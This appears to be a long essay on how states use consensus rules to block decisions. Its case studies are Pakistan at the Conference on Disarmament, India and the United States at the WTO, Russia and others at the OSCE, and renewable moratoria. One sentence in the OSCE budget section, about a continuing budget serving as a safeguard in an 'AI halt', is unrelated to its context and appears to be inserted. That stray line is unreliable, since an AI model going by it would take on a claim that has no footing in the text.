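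Votes in the First Committee provide a different kind of evidence, because states there must take a position and no single state can block the result. In November 2025 the Committee voted separately on a paragraph urging the Conference to adopt a programme of work, bearing in mind the one from 2009. The vote was 144 in favour and one against, with five abstentions. Pakistan cast the vote against. Iran abstained, saying it did not want its position read as consent to a treaty that left out existing stocks, which is very close to Pakistan's objection. Russia also abstained, but its complaint was about space.

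This evidence suggests that Pakistan has some support, but not much, though the vote may understate it. A government can support a paragraph about the 2009 programme without risk if it knows that Pakistan will stop the talks anyway. India, for instance, can favour a cut-off treaty in public without having to decide what limits it would accept. A better test would be whether other states objected if Pakistan withdrew its objection, as the United States did in 2009. Failing that, records of private consultations would show which states asked for delay, and an invitation to negotiate elsewhere would show which of the treaty's supporters were willing to attend.

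Pakistan also disputes the charge that it is the problem. Akram said in 2010 that it had been "inflexible" for only some months of a deadlock that had already lasted 12 years. Pakistan argued that it was ready to negotiate on nuclear disarmament, weapons in space and assurances to states without nuclear weapons, and that other members were refusing. It does campaign for such assurances, and Arab News' *Three Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolutions pass amid Indian, Israeli opposition* reports that the First Committee approved its resolution on them by 122 votes to none. But Pakistan risks little by offering to negotiate on subjects that others are certain to refuse, and the American diplomats considered its proposal to negotiate on all four core issues a diversion.

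### Discussion instead of negotiation

In 2018, 2022, 2024 and 2025 the Conference took the less ambitious step of setting up subsidiary bodies, which are working groups open to all members, to discuss the subjects on its agenda. The decisions for 2022, 2024 and 2025 did not give any group a mandate to negotiate a cut-off treaty, but they did provide for an "even allocation of time", much as Pakistan had demanded in August 2009. Pakistan told the First Committee that the Conference had managed substantive work in 2018, 2022 and 2025 because it had moved away from the 2009 programme. An equally fair explanation is that the members could agree on these groups because the groups committed them to so little.

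The members struggled even to agree on reports of their discussions. In 2024 they adopted a report from each of the five groups, but the reports mainly recommended that the groups continue in 2025. The members re-established the groups on 30 January 2025, and the groups held 37 half-day meetings between February and August. The Conference on Disarmament lists 25 versions of their draft reports for that year but no adopted report. Ireland said afterwards that some of the drafting had involved attempts to weaken long-agreed language.

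The Conference adopted its annual report on 10 September 2025. The First Committee had adopted its 2024 resolution on the Conference's report without a vote, but in 2025 members requested one, and the resolution passed by 144 to 1 with 22 abstentions. Pakistan, Russia and Iran all voted in favour. Several of the abstaining states were critics of the Conference. New Zealand blamed the use of consensus to decide procedural matters, and Austria said that the Conference could not be "held hostage by consensus, interpreted as a veto".

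Much of the argument that day was about who could attend. Ireland complained that members had kept out 16 states in 2025 and 17 the year before. Russia accused Western governments of caring more about observers than about the Conference's work, and said that the United States and Israel had blocked Palestine's application. The United States said it would take "a hard look" at whether the Conference was still fit for purpose.

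Pakistan took over the last presidency of the 2026 session on 17 August. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) said the country would steer negotiations on the annual report and the First Committee's resolution. Its representative, Tahir Hussain Andrabi, defended the Conference's machinery at his first meeting in the chair. In APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026), he argues that the same body negotiated landmark treaties under essentially the same rules, and that a bus is not at fault when its passengers cannot agree on a destination.

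The consensus rule doesn't explain the deadlock by itself, since some member has to want to block. But it lets any one member stop negotiations from starting. Under another rule, talks on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons could have begun in 2009, though a treaty without Pakistan would have left out one of the states whose production it was meant to end.

Andrabi asked delegations to help the Conference adopt its 2026 report by consensus. According to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan steps into Global Security Spotlight with UN Disarmament Presidency*, the General Assembly was expected to adopt the accompanying resolution in November, and Pakistan would also lead consultations on the 2027 agenda. The members will again have to approve that agenda by consensus.

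## How have India and the United States used consensus to hold up WTO decisions?

Pakistan has blocked talks at the Conference on Disarmament for years without getting the concessions it asked for. India did better at the WTO in 2014, when it held up a customs agreement for four months, won lasting protection for its food subsidies and then let the agreement pass. Since 2017, the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals court, the Appellate Body. It is much less clear what the United States wants in return, if anything.

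### The Bali package

Trade ministers adopted ten decisions as a package in Bali in December 2013. WTO members had been negotiating a much longer agenda, the Doha Round, since 2001, and in 2011 they chose to focus on the parts where agreement looked possible. Two of the ten decisions mattered most to India, according to *India's Stand at the WTO* (2014), a briefing by the Lok Sabha Secretariat, the staff of India's lower house of parliament.

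The Trade Facilitation Agreement, which developed countries had put on the agenda, commits members to simpler customs procedures, such as electronic payments and quicker clearance at ports. The other decision, which India and other developing countries had pushed for, dealt with public stockholding, in which a government buys grain from farmers at a price it sets and stores it for food aid. Members promised not to bring legal challenges against developing countries whose existing stockholding programmes broke a WTO subsidy limit, provided those countries met certain conditions. This "peace clause" was meant to apply while members negotiated a permanent solution.

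Under the two decisions, members had until 31 July 2014 to adopt the protocol adding the Trade Facilitation Agreement to the WTO's rulebook, but until 2017 to find a permanent solution on food stocks.

### How inflation uses up the subsidy limit

WTO rules let a government buy and store as much food as it likes at market prices. If it buys at a price it has set, the purchase counts as support to farmers. Most developing countries must keep such support for a crop within 10% of the value of that crop's production. To calculate this support, officials compare the price the government pays today with a fixed reference price, an average from 1986–88.

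Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of rice a year and its government offers to buy 40 of them. Rice cost 100 a tonne in 1986–88. The government always sets its price at the market level, so farmers never receive anything extra. The rules still count support equal to the current price minus 100, multiplied by 40 tonnes.

| Price per tonne | Support that counts | Value of the whole crop | Support as a share of value |
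|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |
| 120 | 800 | 12,000 | 6.7% |
| 133 | 1,333 | 13,333 | 10% (the limit) |
| 200 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 20% |
| 400 | 12,000 | 40,000 | 30% |

The limit is a percentage of the crop's value, so it also rises with prices, but the support rises faster. The government reaches the limit once prices have risen by a third, which takes about six years at 5% inflation. Once prices have quadrupled, it can offer to buy only 13 tonnes without breaking the rules.

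A government that buys a tenth of the crop or less never reaches the limit, however high prices go, so the problem affects countries with large programmes. India passed a law in 2013 that entitles about two-thirds of its people to subsidised grain, and the Lok Sabha Secretariat expected purchases to grow as a result. The Secretariat also complained that rich countries, which already subsidised their farmers heavily when governments wrote the rules, had kept much larger allowances.

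The example favours India because its hypothetical government never pays above the market price. A programme that pays more does subsidise farmers, and even a guarantee at the market price removes a risk that farmers elsewhere bear. Updating the reference price would correct for inflation but wouldn't resolve those objections.

### India refuses the protocol

On 2 July 2014 India told the committee preparing the protocol that it would find it difficult to join a consensus. Third World Network reported that India wanted an assurance, with visible results, that members would negotiate seriously on food stocks and the other Bali decisions. By 25 July India had gone further and told the General Council to postpone the protocol until members had found the permanent solution on food stocks, according to The Financial Express' *No trade facilitation deal without food security, India tells WTO* (2014).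 On the Bali timetable, that could have meant waiting until 2017.

India did not object to the customs agreement itself. In *Statement on India's stand in the WTO*, Sitharaman (2014), then a junior commerce minister, told parliament that India had already introduced several similar measures on its own. She argued that ministers had negotiated the Bali decisions as a package and had to complete them as one. Developing countries feared that rich ones would lose interest in everything else once they had the customs agreement. Shepherd, a lawyer writing at the time, lends some support to the idea of an exchange, saying that India accepted the package partly because of the peace clause.

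The United States replied on the same day that India made its demand. In *Statement by Ambassador Michael Punke at the World Trade Organization General Council*, Punke (2014) reminded members that they had agreed by consensus on a timetable, which set July 2014 for the protocol and a target of December 2017 for finishing the work on food stocks, with a progress check in December 2015. He said some members would now keep their word only if they received "new tradeoffs" beyond those negotiated in Bali. He added that it was odd to hear supporters of a permanent solution complain about slow progress when they had submitted their first proposal only nine days earlier.

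Punke had the stronger argument about the timetable. Seven months earlier, India had accepted a schedule that did not make the protocol wait for an agreement on food stocks, though the government that accepted it had since lost an election. But his reply doesn't address India's worry about leverage. The timetable let one side get what it wanted three years before the other, and once the protocol had passed, India would have had nothing left to withhold.

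India was therefore practising open linkage, since both decisions belonged to the same package. After the deal, India demanded a new order for delivering them. *General Council* (2015), a chapter of the WTO's annual report, likewise describes the impasse as a disagreement over the timing of the two decisions.

### The settlement of November 2014

On 31 July the WTO's director-general, Roberto Azevêdo, reported that he could not resolve the disagreement, and the General Council closed its meeting without adopting the protocol, missing the deadline. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2014), Azevêdo later said that the impasse had had a "paralyzing effect" on negotiations in all areas. India was blocking one decision, but other members were reluctant to make new agreements while an existing one was in doubt.

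India and the United States announced an understanding on 13 November, and on 27 November the General Council adopted three decisions together: one on food stocks, the customs protocol, and a work programme on the remaining Bali decisions (Raja 2014, *GC adopts decisions on TF, Food Security and post-Bali work program*). The protocol still needed ratification by two-thirds of the members, which Raja put at 107 out of 160. The Trade Facilitation Agreement entered into force in February 2017.

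The WTO's *Public Stockholding for Food Security Purposes* (2014) improved India's position in some respects but not in others.

| | After Bali, December 2013 | After the General Council, November 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| How long the shield lasts | Until a permanent solution, with doubt about cover after 2017 | Until members adopt a permanent solution, even if they miss 2017 |
| Target for that solution | 2017 | End of 2015, with no penalty for missing it |
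| Where members negotiate it | A work programme in the agriculture committee | Separate, faster sessions |
| The 10% limit and 1986–88 prices | In force | In force |
| Programmes under the shield | Those that existed in December 2013 | The same |

How much India gained depends on what the Bali text had meant. Sitharaman, in *Indian's stand in the WTO*, told the lower house the next day that members had taken a new decision that removed the risk of having no cover after 2017. Azevêdo said that it clarified the old one, according to Third World Network. The US Trade Representative, Michael Froman, also spoke of "clarifying" in a statement in The Hagstrom Report's *WTO allows developing countries to hold food*. If Azevêdo and Froman were right, India won certainty about a promise it already had. That would help explain why the United States agreed, since it would have given up little to unblock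 an agreement it wanted.

Sitharaman said twice that India had achieved this "without any concessions". But India had let the protocol through without the permanent solution it had demanded on 25 July. It accepted terms much closer to its position of 2 July, when it had asked for a serious commitment to negotiate. The shield covers only traditional staple crops, and Raja notes that it does not stop a member from bringing a case under the WTO's separate agreement on subsidies.

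The most valuable change was probably to the default outcome, because the shield would now stay in place until members agreed on a permanent solution. Sitharaman explained that nobody could press India to accept an unsuitable one by threatening to let the shield expire. She also expected the open-ended shield to give other members a reason to settle quickly, but they have not done so.

Members have still not agreed on a permanent solution. The agriculture talks have produced nothing at three successive ministerial conferences, the latest in Yaoundé in March 2026, according to Trade β Blog's *UPDATES* (2025), a running record of the negotiations. On 27 October 2026, negotiators attended a lesson on the history of the talks and then, with one exception, repeated their positions. India can accept the delay because a member that dislikes the shield cannot replace it without a consensus, which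 India could block.

### The block on Appellate Body appointments

When one WTO member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel hears the case, and the losing side may appeal to the Appellate Body. The body should have seven members serving fixed terms, and three of them hear each appeal. Filling a vacancy requires consensus. The United States has blocked new appointments since 2017 (RFD News, *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*), so the seats emptied as terms ended. By 11 December 2019, too few members remained to hear an appeal. All seven seats are now vacant.

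The United States disabled the WTO's appeals court by withholding consent to new appointments as the judges' terms expired, which did not require amending the treaty or persuading other members to abolish the court. In November 2019, 116 members supported a proposal to start filling the seats, and the United States rejected it. On 24 November 2026, Colombia introduced the group's proposal for the 102nd time, now on behalf of 132 members, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

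An empty court also weakens the panels below it. A panel's ruling does not become binding while an appeal is pending, so a member that loses can stop the case by appealing to a court that has no judges. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". The WTO's director of legal affairs counted 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year (Mail & Guardian, *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO*, 2026). The United States appealed a ruling against its tax credits in February 2026, on the same day that it blocked the appointments for the 95th time (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026).

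Twenty-five is a poor measure of the damage, and it could be too high or too low. The WTO's current director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a "myth" that the system has stopped functioning. Members had brought 55 new cases by October 2026 despite the paralysis, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Many losing governments have chosen not to appeal, and others have settled. But a government that knows it can appeal into the void has less reason to offer a good settlement, and nobody can count the cases that other governments may not have bothered to bring.

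### What the United States objects to

The United States complains that the Appellate Body made law when it should have applied it. The US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) traces US concerns about the body back more than 20 years and accuses it of departing from the text of the agreements. In October 2026, the United States told members that it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The complaint stems from specific defeats. RFD News mentions Brazil's successful challenges to American cotton subsidies and export credit guarantees.

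The United States also argues from sovereignty. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), it says that judges who add to the agreed rules bind the country to obligations Congress never approved. Colombia, speaking for the 132, answers that WTO dispute rules require members to fill vacancies as they arise, whatever their views on reform. The United States replies that it cannot accept a fully operating court while members are still discussing how to reform it.

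Colombia's legal argument is strong. A member that objects to a court's rulings can seek to change its mandate, but the treaty does not make the court's existence depend on whether that member succeeds. The consensus rule lets the United States impose that condition anyway by blocking appointments, and in practice the proposal's sponsors cannot override it by a vote.

### Hostage-taking, or an attempt to disable the court?

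If the United States wanted reform, the empty seats would be its leverage, and it would have reason to tell other members what would satisfy it. Some evidence supports this reading. In written answers to Congress in 2020, published in WITA's *USTR Lighthizer on WTO Dispute Settlement*, Robert Lighthizer, then the US Trade Representative, promised to work with any member that acknowledged American concerns.

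But at the hearing that prompted those questions, he also said that if the Appellate Body never came back, "that would be fine" (Fortnam 2020, *USTR*). Either he was bluffing or he wasn't really offering to lift the block in exchange for anything. The Biden administration kept the block in place and, according to Howse in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, wanted members to reconsider appeals as part of a broader reform of dispute settlement.

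Members tried that, setting themselves a deadline of the end of 2024. They had a draft text by February of that year but missed the deadline. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) records no movement on any part of dispute settlement reform since December 2024. In April 2026 the United States went further than asking for better terms, saying that before any engagement could be productive, members would have to reflect on whether a reformed system was possible at all.

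The American block on appointments to the WTO's appeals court isn't hostage-taking in the strict sense, because the United States has not asked for anything unrelated to the court. Before 2020 the block could be read as linkage, with appointments offered in exchange for reform. Since then it has looked more like an objection on the merits by a government that prefers no appeals court to the old one, and perhaps to any. A written American proposal that the other members could accept or reject would help show which it is. If they accepted it and the United States then allowed appointments, the block would have been leverage. The United States offered no such proposal in its statements of April and November 2026.

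The United States' motive for blocking appointments to the Appellate Body may also have changed, because the vacancies now help protect its tariffs. In November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on two additional American duties, one of 25% on Brazilian products and another of 12.5%, both with exemptions. If Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Even a future administration with no complaint about the Appellate Body's reasoning would give up that protection if it let the seats be filled.

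### Aim, power and price

| | India, 2014 | United States, since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A secure shield for food stocks and faster talks | An end to what it sees as judicial overreach, and possibly to the court |
| Default outcome | Old customs rules continue | The court empties |
| Source of power | Others wanted the customs agreement | The default gives the blocker what it wants |
| Price | A firmer peace clause and separate talks | None that the others have managed to identify |
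| Length of block | About four months | More than nine years |

India wanted something that only the other members could give, so it had to reach an agreement with them before they gave up on the WTO or the whole Bali package, as Punke had warned they might. Sitharaman spoke of "immense pressure" on India in those weeks. India's leverage was considerable but short-lived, because it could trade its consent to the protocol only once.

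The United States does not need an agreement. To refuse, it only has to make a short statement at a meeting, and it can refuse again the next month. A member that prefers the outcome without an agreement can demand more for its consent, as in the earlier bargaining example, and here the other members would also struggle to find something to offer. The concession that would interest the United States most is a court with less power over it, which would make the court less useful to everyone else.

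The remaining options are to retaliate or to work around the block. Few members can bear the consequences of punishing the world's largest economy over judicial appointments, but they can agree among themselves on another way to hear appeals. By March 2026, 61 members had joined an interim arrangement to send appeals to arbitrators, which had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement cannot help Brazil with its case.

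## How did Russia use consensus to immobilise the OSCE, and did it act alone?

The United States emptied the WTO's appeals court by letting the judges' terms run out. The same tactic can disable more parts of the OSCE, because all 57 states must regularly consent to its annual budget, its chair and senior officials, and the mandates of its field missions. Russia has blocked decisions of all three kinds since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Other states have also blocked decisions, and some of the longest disputes had little to do with Russia.

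### Missions with an end date

In March 2014, days after Russia annexed Crimea, the OSCE states agreed to send unarmed civilian monitors to Ukraine. This Special Monitoring Mission reported on the fighting in the east of the country for eight years. Its mandate needed renewing every year, and in March 2022, five weeks into the full-scale invasion, Russia refused to renew it. The mandate ran out on 31 March and the mission closed. A smaller OSCE office in Kyiv, which ran reform projects, closed at the end of June after Russia refused to renew its mandate too.

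Russia had used this method before. After its 2008 war with Georgia, it refused to renew the OSCE's mission there unless the other states accepted a separate mission for South Ossetia, which it had just recognised as independent. They declined, and the Georgia mission closed in 2009. In 2017, Azerbaijan refused to renew the mandate of the OSCE office in Armenia, and that office closed too.

In Ukraine the veto probably mattered less than it seems. The mission had already evacuated its foreign staff, and under any voting rule its monitors would have needed Russia's permission to work in Russian-held territory. A majority vote might have kept a smaller mission running on the Ukrainian side. The closure also left some of the mission's Ukrainian staff stranded. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, said in her opening statement in the OSCE's *Thirty-Second Meeting of the Ministerial Council*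 (2025) that three of them were still in detention in December 2025.

### Five years on the budget of 2021

The OSCE's budget for 2021 was €138.2 million, and the states could not agree on another until March 2026. In the meantime, the organisation kept running on monthly allotments, which stayed at the 2021 level while prices rose. A continuing budget like this could also be a safeguard in an AI halt.

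In October 2025 Secretary-General Feridun Sinirlioğlu told the Permanent Council that Austrian prices had risen 27.4% since 2021 (*Unified budget proposal Presentation to the Permanent Council*). By that measure the frozen budget bought about a fifth less than it had in 2021, so a government that wanted a smaller OSCE could get one by waiting. Some departments had 20% to 30% of their posts vacant. The Secretariat was about €2.1 million short, and Sinirlioğlu warned that from November this would affect its ability to run official meetings and pay for electricity and basic IT. The only stopgap was extra spending authority, which the states would also have to approve.

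Several governments blocked the budget in those years. The journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein reports in *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock* (2026) that Russia objected mainly to the activities of the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), which observes elections and monitors human rights. Azerbaijan and Armenia also used their vetoes, because of disputes about the OSCE's work on Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory they had fought over.

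Armenia and Azerbaijan settled their part of the dispute outside the organisation. In August 2025 their foreign ministers met in Washington and signed a joint appeal to close the Minsk Process, the OSCE's mediation effort since 1992. The other states agreed on 1 September. Valtonen said that this removed a major obstacle to the budget, and in October Sinirlioğlu thought an agreement was close.

It did not come that year. Valtonen told ministers in December that all but one state had supported her proposal for 2025, but didn't say which had refused. Liechtenstein says Russia's objections came before the American demands for cuts. That order may point to the United States as the last holdout, but this is only a guess.

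At the same December meeting, the US representative, Brendan Hanrahan, called for the OSCE to cut its annual budget by at least €15 million by December 2026 and return to its "core functions" (Liechtenstein, 2025, *Ministerial Council lays bare the OSCE's mounting challenges and struggle for relevance*). He linked continued American participation to these demands. This leverage differs from a veto because it comes from the funding the OSCE would lose if a large contributor left, so the United States could have made the same threat in an organisation that decided by majority vote.

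### Who obtained what in March 2026

On 19 March 2026 the Permanent Council, where the states' ambassadors meet in Vienna, adopted a budget of about €123.1 million. That was €15.1 million, or 10.9%, less than in 2021. After adjusting for the rise in Austrian prices that Sinirlioğlu had cited, the budget was worth about 30% less. The OSCE (2026) announced that more than 100 of its roughly 2,000 staff would have to leave.

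The United States gained the most from this. It had asked for a cut of at least €15 million and got one nine months before its deadline. Sinirlioğlu had proposed a 2026 budget 16.6% higher than the 2021 budget, largely to pay local field staff on the same scale as UN staff, some of whom earned about twice as much for work in the same place. The states adopted a budget about €38 million below his proposal.

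Russia's gains are harder to find. The Italian Delegation to the OSCE's *OSCE 2026 Unified Budget approved* gives a cut of 8.1% for the autonomous institutions, which include ODIHR. The Secretariat lost 9.1%, leaving aside some shared services, and the field missions lost between 8% and 8.9%. If Russia wanted ODIHR to suffer more than the rest of the organisation, it did not succeed. (None of these cuts is as large as the overall 10.9%, so items outside the list must have lost more. The closure of the Minsk structures probably accounts for some of that.)

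The states adopted the 2027 budget much faster, on 27 November 2026. It came to €123.2 million, and Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026) reports that it included a temporary pay freeze. According to TASS's *OSCE Permanent Council adopts 2027 budget* (2026), Russia's ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, said that Russia had joined the consensus because the drafters had taken its comments into account, and that spending on the humanitarian institutions would stay at its 2026 level. This is Russia's own account of its success, and the gain was small, because the whole budget grew by only 0.1%.

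| State | What it complained about | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan and Armenia | The OSCE's work on Nagorno-Karabakh | Closure of the Minsk structures, at their joint request |
| United States | The size of the budget and work outside the "core functions" | A cut of €15.1 million |
| Russia | ODIHR's activities | An 8.1% cut to the autonomous institutions in 2026, much like the cuts elsewhere, then a freeze |

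Judging by their public explanations, these states were objecting on the merits or using open linkage, and none was clearly taking the budget hostage. The budget paid for both ODIHR and the Minsk structures, and a demand for a smaller budget is plainly about the budget.

Russia may have had a wider aim, since its deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, complained in December 2025 about the "Ukrainisation" of the OSCE's whole agenda. But Valtonen had just told the same meeting that holding Russia accountable was central to Finland's year in the chair. It would be odd for a government to willingly fund an organisation with that priority, however good it is.

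### The chair and the senior posts

One state chairs the OSCE each year. That state's foreign minister leads the organisation, and its ambassador runs the Permanent Council. Estonia was the only candidate for 2024, but Russia refused to accept it. In December 2023, a month before the term began, the states settled on Malta, which is in the European Union but not NATO. Finland chaired in 2025 even though it had joined NATO in 2023, because the states had chosen it in 2021 and a later objection could not undo that decision.

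The OSCE also needs consensus to appoint its secretary-general and the heads of its three institutions for human rights, media freedom and national minorities. All four posts fell vacant in July 2020 and stayed empty until December. Azerbaijan, Tajikistan and Türkiye, not Russia, started that dispute. Each objected to a new term for at least one of two officials, and the arrangement for all four then collapsed. The posts were vacant again from September to December 2024, after the states had agreed only to a nine-month extension.

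The contest to chair the OSCE in 2027 is the clearest evidence that Russia was not the only state to block consensus. Cyprus was a candidate, but Türkiye, which does not recognise its government, blocked it. Finland's deputy foreign minister, Pasi Rajala, said in December 2025 that his country had "spared no effort" to reach an agreement on Cyprus, according to Kosovo Online's *OSCE 50 years after the Helsinki Act remains blocked*. Switzerland inherited the dispute when it took over the chair in January 2026.

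The six candidates by late November 2026 were Armenia, Austria, Azerbaijan, Cyprus, Georgia and Norway. ABC Color's *El consejo ministerial de la OSCE se cierra sin acuerdo* (2026) reports that Russia routinely blocks NATO members (Norway is one), that Türkiye rejects Cyprus, and that the European Union rejects Georgia. So EU governments, which complain about Russia's vetoes, were using the same power against Georgia.

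Switzerland tried to get round these objections with a package. The OSCE (2026) announced on 20 November that the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, had proposed settling the chairs for 2027 to 2029 together. According to ABC Color, Azerbaijan would go first, with Norway, Austria and Armenia in the following years, but Report's *OSCE chairmanship deadlock threatens organization's future, Cassis says* (2026) lists all six candidates as part of the package.

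Choosing the chairs for several years as a package was reasonable, since a state might accept a chair it disliked in one year to get one it wanted in another. But if Norway and Cyprus are in the same package, either Russia's objection to Norway or Türkiye's objection to Cyprus blocks both. Leaving out the disputed candidates removes some objections but may create new ones from the states that backed them.

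The ministers met in Lugano on 3 and 4 December 2026 and left without choosing a chair for 2027. Switzerland's term ends on 31 December. Its state secretary, Alexandre Fasel, warned at the close of the meeting that without a chair there would be no Permanent Council, no decisions and no dialogue. Cassis spoke more mildly of a "transitional operating mode". UA.News' *Zakończyło się spotkanie Rady Ministerialnej OBWE w Lugano* reported that talks would continue in Vienna in the following days.

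The deadline puts the least pressure on states that would not miss the OSCE, which may favour Russia over Türkiye. But Russia has its own reasons to keep a forum where it sits with the United States and the rest of Europe, and it joined the consensus on both budgets in 2026.

### Ways to work without everyone's consent

The OSCE's supporters have kept parts of it running without asking Russia, most directly by paying for them separately. In November 2022 the Secretariat started a Support Programme for Ukraine with money from donors, so the programme did not need a new mission mandate or a share of the common budget. Valtonen said it helps to register missing children and supports their rehabilitation. This work is useful, but it does not replace monitors along a front line.

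Finland also set up a Helsinki+50 Fund for voluntary contributions. By December 2025, 17 countries had pledged more than €17 million, about an eighth of the OSCE's 2021 budget. *Consensus or Collapse?* (Kantaria, 2026), a brief for the Stimson Center in Washington, recommends more such funding but warns against letting donors restrict it to their own preferences, because they would then gain much of the influence that the blocking state loses.

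The chair can also hold events on its own authority. Russia blocked the OSCE's annual human rights meeting in 2021, and since 2022 successive chairs have convened a conference in Warsaw in its place. More than 1,800 people took part in 2026, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's page *Swiss chairpersonship of the OSCE for 2026* (2026). This workaround needs a chair, so a vacancy in 2027 would threaten it too.

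The Moscow Mechanism, which the states agreed on at a conference in Moscow in 1991, is harder to block. If one of the 57 states believes that another is seriously endangering the OSCE's human rights commitments, it can start an investigation by independent experts with the support of nine others, and the state under investigation cannot stop it. Governments have used the mechanism several times since the invasion to examine the deportation of Ukrainian children, the detention of civilians and the treatment of prisoners of war. In July 2022, 38 states also used it to commission a report on repression inside Russia. Russia did not cooperate, so the expert worked from outside the country.

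The experts can establish facts and make recommendations, but they cannot order anyone to do anything. Unlike the monitoring mission, though, the mechanism has no expiry date, so Russia cannot end it by refusing to renew it. Russia would need a consensus to abolish it, and any other participating state could block that.

### Consensus minus one

The OSCE has one procedure for acting against a state without its consent. In Prague in January 1992, when the organisation was still called the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, its members agreed that they could take political steps against a state that had clearly and grossly violated its commitments and had not corrected the violation. All the other states must agree, so diplomats call the procedure "consensus minus one". The steps can apply only outside the territory of the state concerned.

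The members used it within months. In July 1992 they suspended Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, for its part in the war in Bosnia. Russia did not object. The suspension lasted until 2000.

Belarus is the obvious obstacle to using the procedure against Russia, because its objection alone would prevent a suspension. Russian troops invaded Ukraine partly from Belarusian territory, and at the ministerial meeting of December 2025 Belarus delivered a statement on behalf of both countries. Other states might also object, since eight states, including Kazakhstan, Serbia and Azerbaijan, joined a separate Russian statement at the same meeting. Joining a statement is a much smaller step than protecting Russia from suspension, but some of the eight could well be unwilling to set a precedent that others might use against them.

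Many governments also prefer to keep Russia in the OSCE. Kantaria advises against suspension because it would damage the organisation as a place for dialogue. The OSCE has also prepared plans for a role in Ukraine after a ceasefire, and that role would need Russian cooperation. The Yugoslav case supports this caution, because Yugoslavia still controlled access to its territory after suspension took away its veto. In 1993 it refused to let the organisation's monitors stay in Kosovo, Sandžak and Vojvodina unless it got its seat back. The other states did not restore the seat, and the monitors had to leave.

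Suspending Russia would probably have helped Estonia in 2023, if Belarus had not then objected. It would not have ended the budget dispute between Armenia and Azerbaijan or the American threat to leave. Türkiye could still have blocked Cyprus for 2027, and any EU member could have blocked Georgia.

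## How do expiry dates create repeated hold-ups?

Russia could close the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine because the mission's mandate had an end date. A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless states renew it. States that want to keep the measure need everyone's consent each time it is due to expire, and the state that would mind losing it least can demand the most in return for renewing it.

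### The price of renewing

In the earlier worked example, a decision was worth 90 to the other states and 2 to a blocker, which could expect 44 for its consent. Suppose the decision creates a measure that lasts ten years and is equally valuable each year. If the states instead adopt it for two years at a time, each decision is worth 18 to the others and 0.4 to the blocker. The blocker can then expect 8.8 for each of its five consents, which again totals 44.

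Changes between renewals can increase what the other states give up to keep a measure, though short terms alone do not. If the measure unexpectedly doubles in value to them after four years, perhaps because businesses have come to depend on it, they give up 17.8 at each later renewal and the total rises to 71. A state that had no objection at the start may also develop one, or notice what another state got at the last renewal.

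The talks can also fail at every renewal. If each renewal had a 5% chance of failing, a measure with two-year terms would have a 57% chance of lasting 24 years, and one with four-year terms would have a 77% chance.

States therefore have a reason to fight over the length of the next term, because a state that expects to use its leverage again wants a short renewal and those tired of making concessions want a long one.

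### Twenty-eight years of temporary renewals

In 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded books. They renewed this "e-commerce moratorium" regularly until March 2026, according to *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026), a report from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Members never agreed on what an electronic transmission is, so it is unclear whether the moratorium covered streamed films.

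A renewal usually lasted until the next ministerial conference, about two years later. The texts in eTrade for all's *WTO e-commerce Moratorium* show that the terms became stricter. In 2017 ministers extended the moratorium until their next session, planned for 2019, without providing for a delay. In 2022 they added a final date, which they or the General Council could extend. In 2024 they wrote that the moratorium would expire at the next conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first. India, South Africa and Indonesia had strongly opposed the 2024 renewal, according to White & Case's *WTO Extends E-Commerce Tariff Moratorium as Broader Negotiations Continue*. The stricter wording may have been a concession that helped win their consent.

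Members usually renewed a second moratorium at the same time. It barred "non-violation complaints" under TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. In such a complaint, a member challenges a measure that breaks no rule but deprives it of a benefit it expected. Developing countries want this moratorium so that they can, for example, license a patented medicine to another manufacturer without facing a case over the patent holder's lost sales. According to The Wire's *WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference ends in deadlock and exposes deep fault lines*, developing countries usually accepted the e-commerce moratorium in exchange for developed countries accepting the TRIPS one.

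The exchange was stable while both sides had something to lose on the same date. Members extended both moratoria in 2024 (International Trade Today, *WTO Members Extend E-Commerce Moratorium at MC13*, 2024), so both came up for renewal again in 2026.

### Who refused what in Yaoundé

Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 March 2026 for the WTO's 14th ministerial conference (MC14). The United States wanted to make the e-commerce moratorium permanent, which would have ended the bargaining over renewals. It lowered its demand during the talks, and by the last day ministers were discussing a four-year extension plus a one-year buffer, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld, *US vows to seek WTO alternatives after Cameroon meeting fails* (2026). Brazil first proposed two years, then four with a review halfway through, but too few members supported the second offer.

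USTR said in its press release after the conference that 164 members had agreed to an extension to 31 December 2030 and that Brazil and Türkiye had blocked it. But 164 is the WTO's whole membership minus two, so the figure includes every government that kept quiet. An African participant told the journalist D. Ravi Kanth that several small countries lacked the influence to block at the end (Kanth 2026, *MC14*).

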